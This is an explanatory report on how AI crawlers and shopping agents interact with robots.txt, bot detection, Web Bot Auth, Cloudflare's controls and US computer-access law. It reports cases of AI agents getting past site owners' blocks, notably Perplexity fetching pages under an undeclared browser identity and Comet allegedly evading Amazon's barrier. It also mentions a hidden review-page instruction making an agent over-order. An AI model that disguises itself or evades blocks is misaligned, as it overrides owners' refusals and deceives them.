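Operators of training crawlers still have some reasons to comply. Liu and colleagues note that a draft code of practice under the European Union's AI Act required signatories to respect robots.txt. A company that wants to license a publisher's archive also has reason to avoid being caught taking it without permission. These pressures are strongest on large, well-known companies, which fits the finding that most of their crawlers obeyed while the fetchers behind little-known apps did not.

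Bad publicity seems to have had a limited effect on access. In July 2024, a month after news reports that Perplexity was ignoring robots.txt, 26 reputable news sites in the study by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues replaced a partial ban on its crawler with a complete one. The new ban was also in robots.txt, so it would not stop a crawler that ignores the file.

A site owner cannot tell from server logs whether Google or Apple respects a ban on training. Googlebot and Applebot collect pages for both search and training, so an owner who blocks them also loses search visitors. To refuse only training, the owner must disallow Google-Extended or Applebot-Extended in robots.txt, but no crawler uses these names in its requests. Googlebot fetches the page whether or not Google-Extended is disallowed, and Google controls what happens to the copy.

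## Does robots.txt apply to an agent that a person has sent?

Robots.txt was meant for crawlers that collect training data or build a search index. It is less clear whether it applies when a person asks a chatbot to read a page or tells an agent to buy something there. AI companies disagree about this, and each side can cite wording in the standard to support its view.

### The wording of the standard

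In the standard, Koster and colleagues describe crawlers as "automated clients", where a client is any program that requests pages. Their example is a search engine's crawler. They mention browsers separately, as clients that display a page. They say the rules exist because owners may find it inconvenient if crawlers visit every address on a site.

Taken literally, "automated clients" includes ChatGPT-User and every browser agent, because software sends their requests. But the example and the stated reason both concern bulk collection, which would leave out a program that fetches one page because someone asked for it. Alex Kozak, a policy consultant who used to work on copyright at Google, discussed this ambiguity in a 2024 Techdirt article, *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My*. He noted that for decades "crawler" had meant a system that requests addresses in bulk and chooses the next one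 by a fixed method. He suggested either extending the standard to agents or writing separate rules for them.

Both readings give odd results at the coffee grinder shop. Its robots.txt bars all crawlers from /checkout/, which makes sense for search engines because they have no use for a payment page. If the rule also covers agents, an agent that a customer has sent to buy a grinder must stop before paying, although the shop would probably welcome the sale. The shop may have written the rule years before agents could buy anything, so the rule is poor evidence of what the shop wants now. But if the file covers only bulk crawlers, an agent is free to ignore it even when the shop has barred that agent by name.

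A browser agent on the user's computer usually identifies itself as an ordinary browser, so a site owner can't bar it by name in robots.txt. The owner can address it only through the asterisk group, which covers every program the file doesn't name.

### Operators' policies

In its documentation, OpenAI gives site owners two names to use in robots.txt, GPTBot for training and OAI-SearchBot for search. For ChatGPT-User, OpenAI writes that "robots.txt rules may not apply", because users initiate its visits. Until 9 December 2025, the documentation presented robots.txt as a control for all three bots, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.

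Perplexity's fetcher, Perplexity-User, generally ignores robots.txt, and the company gives the same reason, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. The trade blog No Hacks reports that Google's user-triggered fetchers ignore it too, including Google-Agent, which can act on a page as well as read it. Anthropic promises that its three bots, including Claude-User, will obey the file. It tells site owners that blocking Claude-User prevents Claude from retrieving their pages in response to a user's question.

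| Operator | Bot that visits at a user's request | Does it follow robots.txt? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | Rules "may not apply" |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Generally not |
| Google | User-triggered fetchers, including Google-Agent | No |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Yes |

OpenAI does not explain when robots.txt rules apply to ChatGPT-User, so a site owner who disallows it can't know whether the block will work. Observers are also unsure. No Hacks lists OpenAI among the operators whose fetchers respect robots.txt, but Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, warns that most user-triggered fetchers ignore it and advises owners to block the requests at the server instead.

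Barring the wrong bot can also hurt a site. Search Engine Journal points out that some sites bar both OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User to keep AI traffic away. These sites lose their place in ChatGPT's search answers because OAI-SearchBot obeys robots.txt, but ChatGPT-User may still fetch their pages.

Anthropic's promise covers the bots that crawl and fetch pages. The company has a separate policy page for its hosted browsers, which use the name Claude-Agent and might place orders. These browsers do identify themselves. In *Duet is a polite agent*, Loosemore (2026) describes trying a preview of Duet, Anthropic's personal agent, on a website about bin collections. Duet's browser added "claude-agent" to its user-agent string, and Loosemore urged other companies to do the same.

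### The agent as the user's browser

Operators that ignore robots.txt argue that their agents do what a browser does. In 2024, after *Wired* reported that Perplexity's chatbot was bypassing the file, a spokesperson replied that "the agent acts on the user's behalf to retrieve the URL". On this view, the result is the same as if the user had opened the page, copied the text and pasted it into the chatbot. Chrome is also a program, and nobody expects it to check robots.txt before it opens a page. According to Fast Company Middle East, Perplexity's position is that a site that would show a page to a person should also show it to that person's bot.

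Google has some older fetchers of this kind, which read a page aloud or verify that someone owns a site, and they also bypass robots.txt. Montti acknowledges in *Perplexity Says Cloudflare Is Blocking Legitimate AI Assistants* that these are not quite like an AI assistant. But if robots.txt applied to every automated request, a site that barred all bots would also shut out people who need a program to read its pages to them.

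In the spokesperson's example, the user supplies the address. Someone using a research agent supplies only a question, and the software chooses the pages, sometimes hundreds of them, from search results and links, which is much closer to crawling. PPC Land reports that site operators have seen more than one OpenAI bot arrive for the same prompt.

Suppose 500 people ask questions that each send an agent to 40 of the shop's pages. The server receives 20,000 requests, as many as a crawler would make copying a catalogue of 20,000 pages. If most of the requests are for the same few popular products, the shop can serve cached copies with little load. If they are for obscure products, the load is about as heavy as a crawler's, even though 500 people are waiting for the answers.

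An ordinary browser also keeps the page on the user's computer, whereas a hosted agent sends it to the operator's servers, where the operator could store it, reuse it for the next user or train a model on it. Perplexity says that it does not build an index in advance for its assistant or train on the pages the assistant fetches, but a site owner has no way to check. This objection would be much weaker if the model ran on the user's computer, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Kozak's article.

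Publishers also object that no human sees the page when an agent visits it. Lee and Becker treat an advertisement as a sign that the owner wanted a person to see the page, which is why Cloudflare's default for new domains keeps agents off pages with adverts. Publishers do lose income this way, but people with ad blockers do not see the adverts either, and robots.txt has never applied to them. The lost income explains why publishers want agents to obey the file, but it is not a reason to count an agent as a crawler.

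All three objections are weaker for an agent sent to buy a grinder. It opens only a few pages, the shop loses little if someone copies a product description, and the shop earns its money from the order. The comparison with a browser therefore suits transactional agents better than research agents, although transactional agents can do more damage. Robots.txt was designed to limit load and copying, which are not the main risks from a program that can use a payment card.

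### Cloudflare's dispute with Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of evading site owners' bans. Some Cloudflare customers had barred Perplexity's bots in robots.txt and blocked them with a firewall, which refuses requests before they reach the site. These customers complained that Perplexity could still access their content.

In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe how Cloudflare investigated Perplexity. Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, barred all bots from them in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's declared bots with a firewall. It then asked Perplexity about the domains and received detailed answers about their content.

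Cloudflare concluded that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, Perplexity fetched the pages under an undeclared identity that looked like an ordinary browser. It attributed 3 to 6 million requests a day to this identity, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared fetcher. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared traffic. When that block worked, Perplexity's answers became less specific, which suggests the earlier details had come from the pages themselves.

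Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused an assistant with a crawler. Contrary Research's *Debating the Open Internet* quotes its statement that its agents "only fetch content when a real person requests something specific". Perplexity also disputed the evidence, suggesting that Cloudflare either wanted publicity or had mistaken someone else's traffic for Perplexity's. It said the traffic came from BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud for its customers. PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity* reports that Perplexity put its own use of BrowserBase at fewer than 45,000 requests a day. That is at most 1.5% of the traffic Cloudflare had attributed to the undeclared identity.

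A mistake of this kind could make Cloudflare's daily totals far too high, because they depend on how it recognises bots that don't identify themselves. It would not explain the results from the test domains, because other BrowserBase customers are unlikely to have known that the domains existed, and Perplexity's own answers contained their content. Daring Fireball's *Cloudflare* (2025), a blog post on the dispute, adds that Perplexity never addressed the charge that it switched to a generic browser identity when a site refused its declared bots.

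Perplexity has a better case that it wasn't crawling. Cloudflare's staff asked about particular domains, so every fetch in the test followed a question from a user. The test shows that Perplexity fetched pages it had been asked not to, but not that it was collecting pages in bulk. If an agent counts as the user's browser, Perplexity was entitled to ignore robots.txt on those domains.

Evading a firewall is harder to defend than ignoring a request in robots.txt, because a firewall rule is the site owner's refusal, and a visitor that returns under another identity overrides it. Comparing the agent to a browser doesn't justify this, since Chrome doesn't identify itself as something else when a site blocks it. Perplexity and Cloudflare both had a financial interest in the dispute. Perplexity's product depends on access to other people's pages, while Cloudflare sells bot blocking and had launched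 a marketplace for charging crawlers only a month earlier. Amazon has since sued Perplexity over an agent that shops on Amazon's site.

Corral and colleagues cited OpenAI as an example of good conduct. In the same test, ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped. It also stopped when they replaced the ban with a block page. Four months later, OpenAI removed ChatGPT-User from the promise in its documentation to follow robots.txt, so an agent that obeys robots.txt in one test may not obey it later.

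### How often fetchers reach disallowed pages

TollBit found that about 15% of AI page fetchers reached disallowed addresses on European sites in the first half of 2026, but this is an average over bots that behave very differently. Search Engine Journal reports that a few bots were responsible for most of the bypasses. ChatGPT-User fetched disallowed pages from almost half of the European sites whose robots.txt barred it by name, and the shares for Bytespider and Youbot were about as high. ChatGPT-User did so on more sites than any other bot.

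TollBit counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the operator's policy. If Claude-User fetched such a page, it would break Anthropic's promise, but ChatGPT-User can do so without contradicting OpenAI's documentation. The count therefore measures how often requests go against site owners' instructions, including when the operator never promised to follow them. TollBit also sells access controls, so it benefits if owners decide that robots.txt is not enough.

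ChatGPT-User visits a page only when someone's question leads to it, so it may never have tried to visit the remaining half of the sites, and they are not evidence that it obeyed robots.txt. The contrast with Cloudflare's test fits OpenAI's change of policy, but it may instead reflect differences between the tests, since Cloudflare used a few empty domains and TollBit monitored working websites.

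Claude-User is the one fetcher in the table above whose operator promises to obey robots.txt. Only 9% of European sites disallow it, compared with 26% of North American sites. For Perplexity-User, which generally ignores the file, the shares are 13% and 26%.

### Rules about how content may be used

Ordinary robots.txt rules cover which pages a program may fetch, but not what happens to the content afterwards. *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google explained this in a video in October 2026. Several proposals would add rules about later use, and Google backed one of them before the end of that month.

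That proposal is a shared way to refuse AI training. Kessler (2026), in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*, describes how it works. The owner writes an ordinary group of rules but puts a use where the name of a bot would normally go:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to following the signal on 30 October 2026. Anthropic says it has begun to recognise it and is extending this across its services. Microsoft will follow it from 1 February 2027, and Google plans to do so early in 2027. Until now, a site owner who wanted to refuse training had to list each company's crawler by name and keep the list up to date.

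Under this proposal, a site owner who uses the asterisk group to bar every crawler from every page has still expressed no preference about training. To express one, the owner must add the new group.

The opt-out also does not restrict an agent that reads a page to answer someone's question, because Kessler explains that training here means using content to change the parameters of a generative AI model. Google plans to apply the signal more broadly by also treating it as a ban on Google-Extended, which controls whether the Gemini app may draw on a site's pages for its answers. If an owner objects only to training, their site could therefore disappear from those answers unless they explicitly allow Google-Extended.

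Cloudflare's Content Signals put several preferences on one line of robots.txt, such as:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes,ai-train=no,use=reference
```

The "use" field, which Cloudflare began testing in July 2026, describes what a bot may keep and pass on. Lee and Becker define three levels. "Immediate" means the bot may interact with the site but must not store or reuse anything. "Reference" means it may index the page, quote excerpts and link back. "Full" means it may summarise and reproduce the content.

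These values are preferences and block nothing by themselves. Cloudflare says it will withdraw verified status from bots that abuse them, and it blocks unverified bots by default. Many site owners may never choose the values themselves, because Cloudflare adds "use=reference" for customers who let it manage their robots.txt. *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point* (Manic, 2026) reports that Cloudflare also writes other rules by default from three general settings, which cannot express a different policy for each crawler.

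The AI Preferences working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is trying to agree on a common vocabulary for such preferences. Its draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), covers how automated systems use "digital assets", meaning content such as text and images. In August, Keller and Thomson warned that the draft did not reflect a consensus of the group. By then, a companion document on how to put the preferences into robots.txt had lapsed, according to Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage*.

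### Browse but not buy

A shop might want to let agents compare its grinders but not order them, perhaps because it has had trouble with returns. The table shows how closely the shop could express this preference with each kind of signal.

| Signal | What an owner can state | Closest to "browse but not buy" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robots.txt rules | Which programs may fetch which paths | A ban on the checkout pages |
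| Shared training opt-out | Whether content may be used to train AI models | Nothing |
| Content Signals | Whether bots may use content for search or training, and what they may keep | Nothing |
| AI Preferences draft | How automated systems may use content | Nothing |

The levels of the "use" field rank bots by what they keep, although the strictest level, "immediate", mentions interaction. An agent that orders ten grinders satisfies "immediate" if it stores none of the shop's text, but an agent that saves a product description for later does not, even if it orders nothing. Cloudflare's Transact category does cover checkouts, but an owner cannot write it into robots.txt.

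The IETF group does not seem to be moving towards covering purchases either. When it reviewed its use cases in April 2026, it discussed training, use and presentation, according to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026). All of these concern what happens to content, whereas placing an order is an action on the shop and may involve no copying.

An ordinary rule comes closest:

```
User-agent: Google-Agent
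Disallow: /checkout/
```

This disallows the checkout for Google's agent but leaves the product pages open. Google says it ignores such rules, so the line would have no effect. Even an agent that followed the rule could place an order if the shop's software accepts orders at an address outside /checkout/. Robots.txt rules cannot specify an HTTP method. If a shop shows the cart and accepts the order at the same address, the owner cannot allow the GET request that displays the cart while forbidding the POST request that submits the order. The file also cannot set a spending limit, cap the number of items or require the customer to confirm.

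The shop's server can do better, because it can check the method and address of every request before responding. It could send product pages to a visitor that identifies itself as Claude-Agent but refuse that visitor's orders. This would work only with agents that identify themselves.

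## Can a website recognise agents and turn them away?

A server can refuse any request, but to turn away only agents, it has to work out which requests come from them. An online shop that wants agents to browse but only people to order can check the name a visitor gives, its IP address, its behaviour and whether it passes a test designed for humans. All four checks are much weaker against a browser agent running on the customer's own computer than against a crawler.

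### What a site can check

The user-agent string identifies only agents whose operators want sites to recognise them. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a proposal for signing requests, explains that even an honest operator has a reason to use a browser's name. Many agents run on Chromium, the software Chrome is built on, and a site may display its pages incorrectly to a visitor it does not recognise as a browser. The browser name that a local agent sends is accurate, but the site cannot use it to determine whether a person or an agent is clicking.

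IP addresses are better evidence when an operator publishes a list of the ones it uses. But many operators rent servers, and Meunier and Major explain that the operator and the cloud company may then list the same addresses. Dedicated addresses are slow and expensive to buy, and may come with a bad reputation from an earlier owner. A local agent uses the customer's home connection, so the shop can't block the agent's address without also blocking the customer.

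Crawlers are easier to recognise by their behaviour than agents are. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) lists the usual signs of a bot as many requests, short gaps between them and an apparent attempt to fetch the whole site. An agent that opens five pages and buys a grinder may show none of these. Subtler signs include the pasted text and missing mouse movements that Wang and colleagues recorded, but some people also paste their address or navigate by keyboard.

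If agents are rare, many of the visitors that even an accurate detector turns away will be human. Suppose a shop gets 10,000 visits a day, 200 of them from agents, and its detector catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. It will stop 180 agents and 98 people, so about 35% of the visitors it turns away will be human.

Human-verification tests, often called CAPTCHAs, are easy for a person and hard for software. They can stop a hosted agent halfway through a task. A local agent's user is often at the same screen and can complete the test. Passing it shows at most that a person was there at that moment, not that a person will press the order button.

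### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth, which Meunier and Major propose, lets a site verify a bot's identity through a cryptographic signature. The bot's operator signs requests with a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes the matching public key at a fixed address on its own domain so that anyone can check the signatures.

Suppose an operator with the domain agent.example sends an agent to look at the grinder. The request would look roughly like this, with the key's name and the signature shortened:

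```
GET /grinders/steel
Signature-Agent: visit="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: visit=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="visit");
    tag="web-bot-auth"; created=1790000000;
    expires=1790010800; keyid="x7Pq"
Signature: visit=:mF9x:
```

The Signature-Agent line gives the location of the public key for the shop to use. The next line lists what the signature covers, here the shop's domain and the Signature-Agent line. It also identifies the key and gives the signature's creation and expiry times, which are three hours apart. The last line is the signature.

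The shop's server gets the public key from agent.example, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature. The check fails if someone used a different private key or changed anything the signature covers. If it succeeds, the shop still has to decide whether to admit the agent. A company such as Cloudflare can check the signature for the shop.

A valid signature proves that the sender holds a key published at that address, so the shop can recognise the same sender next time. Meunier and Major explain that the signature does not reveal who runs the agent, and is not evidence that the agent is harmless or that anyone approved the request. If the key is on openai.com, the shop can reasonably conclude that OpenAI runs the agent, because it already knows who owns that domain. With an unfamiliar domain, the shop can tell only whether the same sender has visited before. An operator with a bad reputation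 can switch to a new address.

The signature also provides no evidence of what the customer agreed to, such as buying a grinder for no more than $90. If a hidden instruction in a review page causes the agent to order ten grinders, the agent's signature on that order will be just as valid as on the order the customer wanted.

The minimum signature is better suited to reading than buying because it needs to cover only the shop's domain. A signature made for viewing a product page would also be valid on an order, and anyone who intercepted it could reuse it at the same shop until it expired. The draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. An agent can limit reuse further by also signing the request method, the path and a summary of the order's contents, and by adding a single-use number. The draft does not require these measures because most automated requests are GETs, but a shop that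 accepts orders from agents has good reason to require them.

If someone steals the private key, the operator's only remedy is to remove the matching public key from its domain. Sites with a stored copy will keep accepting the stolen key until they fetch the list again, which could take a day with the settings in the draft's example. So the scheme is easier to use for hosted agents than for local ones, because an operator can protect a key on its own servers far better than one installed on millions of home computers.

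### Progress towards a standard

Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard. The IETF working group's page, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, gave April 2026 as the date for submitting the technical specifications for approval and August for the operational advice. In September it still showed no documents for either date. In July, the IETF listed the proposal by Meunier and Major, of Cloudflare and Google, as an individual draft that the group had not adopted. They published a revised version on 6 August.

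The group's charter rules out developing ways to authenticate the user behind an agent or to tell unsigned bots from people, both of which would matter to the grinder shop. Even a finished standard would therefore not help the shop identify a local agent that does not sign its requests.

It is unclear how many agents sign their requests. The draft lists existing implementations, but Meunier and Major say that most HTTP requests carry no signature. They warn sites not to infer anything from a missing signature, since an unsigned request may come from a person, an ordinary program or a bot that is hiding.

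### How Cloudflare's controls changed

Many site owners leave bot detection to Cloudflare. The plan Lee and Becker announced in July 2026 included, besides the new default for pages with adverts, a rule for crawlers that combine search with training. From 15 September, the stricter of a site's search and training settings would apply to these crawlers. Because Googlebot serves both purposes, a site that blocked training would also have blocked Googlebot and lost visitors from Google's search results.

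Cloudflare changed this part of the plan, according to Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*. On 15 September it introduced a setting called "Disallow AI Training", which made four choices for training crawlers:

| Setting | Crawlers for both search and training | Crawlers for training only |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Admitted | Admitted |
| Disallow AI Training | Admitted if Cloudflare labels them Accountable, with a request in robots.txt not to train | Blocked |
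| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages |
| Block | Blocked everywhere | Blocked everywhere |

The Accountable label covers the crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft. Rijo reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites refuse AI training and fewer than 1% refuse search, so the original plan would have forced many owners into a choice they did not want. But the new setting relies on the three companies keeping their promises, because their crawlers still receive the page.

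"Disallow AI Training" has no counterpart for Agent traffic. The setting makes sense for crawlers because they can index a page without training on it. An equivalent for agents would have to separate reading from acting, which the Agent category does not do. Site owners can allow agents, block them, or block them only on pages with adverts, the default that Lee and Becker announced for new domains. Rijo found that a Cloudflare documentation page last updated on 1 July still described the abandoned rule for Googlebot after the September change, so owners should check the settings on their own dashboards.

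The default for agents protects publishers' advertising income but does little for shops. Checkout pages rarely have adverts, so the default would leave them open to agents, even though agents can do the most damage there.

In October, Cloudflare began checking whether bots it had verified continued to behave well. The checks, described in *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026), cover whether a bot follows robots.txt and slows down when a server replies that it has sent too many requests. These are useful tests of a crawler, but an agent could pass both and still buy the wrong product.

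In November, Cloudflare added tools that let site owners see personal agents, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, and manage their access (*See the agents, set the terms*, 2026). Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) describes another control, based on a "Hashed User ID". A hash is a code computed from other data, such as an account name, that does not directly reveal the original. If one person uses an agent to abuse a shop, the shop can block that person's code and still serve the agent's other users.

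Rijo also summarises Cloudflare's argument that blocking intermediaries will stop working. A site could once refuse a visitor who used a VPN, a service that hides the user's IP address, and ask them to switch it off, but Cloudflare argues that this will not be possible when most of a site's traffic comes from agents. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that AI agents are the fastest-growing part of the automated traffic to its customers' sites. Rijo notes that the company gave no figure for agents and no date when they might outnumber people. Cloudflare sells the tools it recommends in place of blocking.

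### The blocks of autumn 2026

Several large companies decided to turn agents away. *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a report in The Verge on most of the cases below, and *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) gives Amazon's reasons in more detail.

| Company | What it restricts | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
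| Amazon | Shopping by Meta's Muse | Security, privacy and transparency; breach of its site policies |
| JPMorgan Chase | Agents' access to accounts | Security |
| Charles Schwab | Agents' access to accounts | Security |
| Yelp | Agents that do not pay for its data licensing programme | It wants payment |
| Delta Air Lines | Ticket bookings by agents | None in the quoted report |

The banks have the strongest security case for blocking agents. Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (2026) reports that customers had been giving agents their passwords, and that Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and Citi also restricted outside tools. The banks want to prevent transactions that go beyond a customer's instructions, but they can't check a transfer against those instructions because they see only a correct password and a request to move money. Sunil's *US banks block AI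 agents amid fears of unauthorized access* (2026) reports that they fear financial losses. The banks also have a commercial interest in remaining the place where customers manage their money, but the security problem would exist without it.

Yelp's reason is purely commercial. An agent that pays is no safer than one that does not, so the restriction serves as a price.

Amazon's security and commercial motives are harder to separate. Bishop reports that Amazon first asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse altogether, then blocked the agent. An agent in a customer's account may be able to see past orders and use saved cards, so the security concern is reasonable. But *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) argues that retailers such as Amazon want to keep people on their own pages, where they can sell advertising and suggest extra purchases. Amazon also has its own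 AI shopping assistant, and TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. If Amazon refused an outside agent that met every security condition it set, that would be better evidence, because security could not then be the main reason.

Other retailers allow agents. Shopify, which supplies software to online shops, has opened its network of shops to them, and Meta has agreements that let Muse buy from Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy. Shopify earns more when its merchants sell more, however the customer arrives. Walmart, like Amazon, sells advertising on its site, so advertising income alone does not explain which retailers block agents. Walmart may have more to gain from a new source of customers because it has a smaller share of online shopping than Amazon.

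Some blocks are accidental. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article, says that human-verification prompts stopped agents even at Walmart, which has a partnership with Meta. Walmart's security software evidently treated a welcome agent as an ordinary bot. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) also distinguishes deliberate blocks from cases where a site mistakes an agent for a scraper. Users have reported new failures at Cars.com and Amtrak, but a failed visit does not show whether the company chose to block the agent. Counting such reports would therefore overstate how many companies have a policy against agents.

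Meta, Walmart, Stripe and others have begun work on an open standard for communication between agents and businesses, according to ClawBeat. The standard could prevent accidental blocks, but it would not stop companies like Amazon from blocking agents on purpose.

### The costs to users and shops

*Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* (Neely, 2026) reports that when Amazon blocked Muse, Meta replied that turning away an agent means turning away the customer behind it. Ginzburg (2026) similarly argues in *If you block an AI agent* that when a site refuses an agent, the agent stops sending customers there without complaint. Meta supplies an agent and Ginzburg runs an AI company, so both benefit if sites stay open.

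A site that blocks agents probably loses more sales if customers can easily replace it. Someone who wants a product from Amazon may give up on the agent and order it themselves. Someone who has asked an agent for any good grinder under $90 may never learn that a small shop refused it, and will buy from another. Large companies therefore risk less by blocking agents, although a small shop may be less able to absorb the cost of a disputed order.

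Blocking agents also inconveniences people who do not use them. Neely expects sites to show everyone more human-verification tests as they try to keep agents out. These tests are especially hard for some disabled people, who may also have the most to gain from an agent that can operate a website for them.

### The costs of identification

Identifying the agent is much less intrusive than identifying its user. Meunier and Major forbid operators from tying a signing key to an individual, so all of an operator's users can share one key. A user code, by contrast, lets a site connect one person's visits even if that person never signs in. If the code were the same on every site, companies could combine their records and follow the person across the web.

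A shop needs a customer's name and address to deliver a grinder, so a user code reveals little extra at the checkout. It reveals much more about someone who only wants an agent to read about an illness. Requiring identification for purchases but not for reading would avoid much of this harm to privacy, though publishers still couldn't block one abusive reader without affecting others.

Rescorla and Barnes propose a way to control bots without identifying them. An organisation they call an anchor checks that a bot's operator meets certain conditions, such as being a registered company, and gives it a credential. The bot can then prove to a site that it holds a credential from that anchor without revealing which credential it is. The site can limit how many requests each bot makes, but it can't use the credential to single out an operator or link a bot's separate visits.

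The disadvantage is that a site can no longer block one badly behaved bot by name or review what it did. Rescorla and Barnes add that an operator could obtain many credentials if registration were cheap, and that attempts to break into accounts would be harder to spot. Anonymous credentials therefore seem better suited to reading than to buying, where a shop may later need to investigate a disputed order. The IETF group gave the anonymous and signed proposals 40 minutes each on its July meeting agenda (IETF, 2026), so it had not settled on one approach.

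Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes a related scheme, Private Access Control Tokens, announced with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A site that knows a person from past purchases can issue a token, which the person's agent presents to other sites as anonymous evidence that someone has vouched for its user. This would help established customers most, since someone with no history on a participating site might have no way to get a token.

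### Small operators and competition

Web Bot Auth makes a verifiable identity cheaper, because a small developer can publish a key on an ordinary domain instead of buying a block of IP addresses. But a site still has to accept that identity, and many owners will recognise only the largest companies. If they admit only familiar names, a new agent will have difficulty attracting users because it works on few sites, and sites will have little reason to add an agent with few users.

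Private agreements create a similar barrier. Meta can negotiate with Walmart and pay for access to Yelp, but a three-person company probably can't make such deals with hundreds of businesses, even if its agent is safer than Meta's.

Cloudflare could reduce this problem by checking an operator once for all its customers, but this gives it considerable power over who can use the web. It blocks unverified bots by default, and Lee and Becker describe the loss of trusted status across its network as "a deterrent with teeth". An operator that Cloudflare wrongly rejects could lose access to a large part of the web at once. Lee and Becker acknowledge that their system might not work for users who need to stay anonymous, and that small sources of traffic need privacy. The charter of the IETF group commits the group to avoiding bottlenecks and examining the effects on the web's openness.

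*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a less restrictive approach, in which a site publishes a file called agent-permissions.json that states how agents may interact with it. The grinder shop could use it to state that agents may browse but not buy, which robots.txt cannot express well. The paper argues that sites could then benefit from agents that follow their rules and focus their detection and blocking on those that do not. It suggests that many agents would comply, as many search crawlers do with robots.txt, but like robots.txt, the file would work only if operators chose to obey it.

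## Can a website use the law to keep agents out?

Technical blocks work poorly against an agent that runs in a customer's own browser, so Amazon asked a court to ban one under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US federal law against unauthorised access to computers. In August 2026, an appeals court ruled that the agent's operator had probably not broken that law, because the customer, not the operator, was accessing Amazon's computers. Site owners can still enforce their terms of service, though mainly against their own customers. The legal rules for crawlers come mostly from copyright law, and robots.txt has more legal force in the European Union than in the United States.

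### What the CFAA requires

Congress passed the first version of the CFAA in 1984 to deal with hacking. It is mainly a criminal law, but it also lets victims sue. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), lists what a company must prove. The defendant must have:

1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. without authorisation, or beyond the access it had,
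3. and thereby obtained information
4. from a protected computer, a term that covers almost any computer connected to the internet,
5. with losses of at least $5,000 in one year.

The $5,000 loss requirement could defeat a small shop's claim, because an agent that buys one coffee grinder costs the shop nothing. Amazon met the requirement by counting the hours its employees spent building tools to detect and block Perplexity's agent.

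The Supreme Court narrowed the second requirement in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use for work. The court held that people exceed their access only if they enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, not if they misuse information they are allowed to see. A shop therefore can't use the CFAA against a customer simply for ordering goods to resell, even if its terms forbid that.

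### Public pages and private accounts

Two earlier cases from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, show that a website's legal power to keep a visitor out depends heavily on whether the visitor has to sign in.

In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), hiQ had copied public LinkedIn profiles to help employers predict which staff might leave. LinkedIn told it to stop, and its robots.txt also barred most bots. The judges concluded that the phrase "without authorisation" probably does not apply to pages that anyone can open without a password. A research agent that reads only public pages therefore runs little risk under the CFAA, even if the site owner has objected.

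*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) concerned private accounts. Power ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. With its users' permission, it used their Facebook accounts, and during a promotion it had messages sent to their friends. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP address, but Power carried on from other addresses. The court held that Power had violated the CFAA by continuing after the letter. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that a platform could withdraw a third party's access even if users had willingly shared their credentials.

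The judges compared Power to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can turn that person away despite the friend's permission. Transactional agents also work inside customers' accounts, so a shop that had told an agent's operator to stay away seemed to have a strong case.

### How Amazon's lawsuit developed

Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant, in 2025. Amazon had already told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity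 knowingly changed how the Assistant identified itself after the block.

In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity identify its agent, stop presenting Comet as Google Chrome and respect Amazon's decisions about agents in its store. Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the CFAA and a similar California law. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity replied publicly that Comet stores login details only on the user's device, and that Amazon cared more about showing people advertisements than about making shopping easier.

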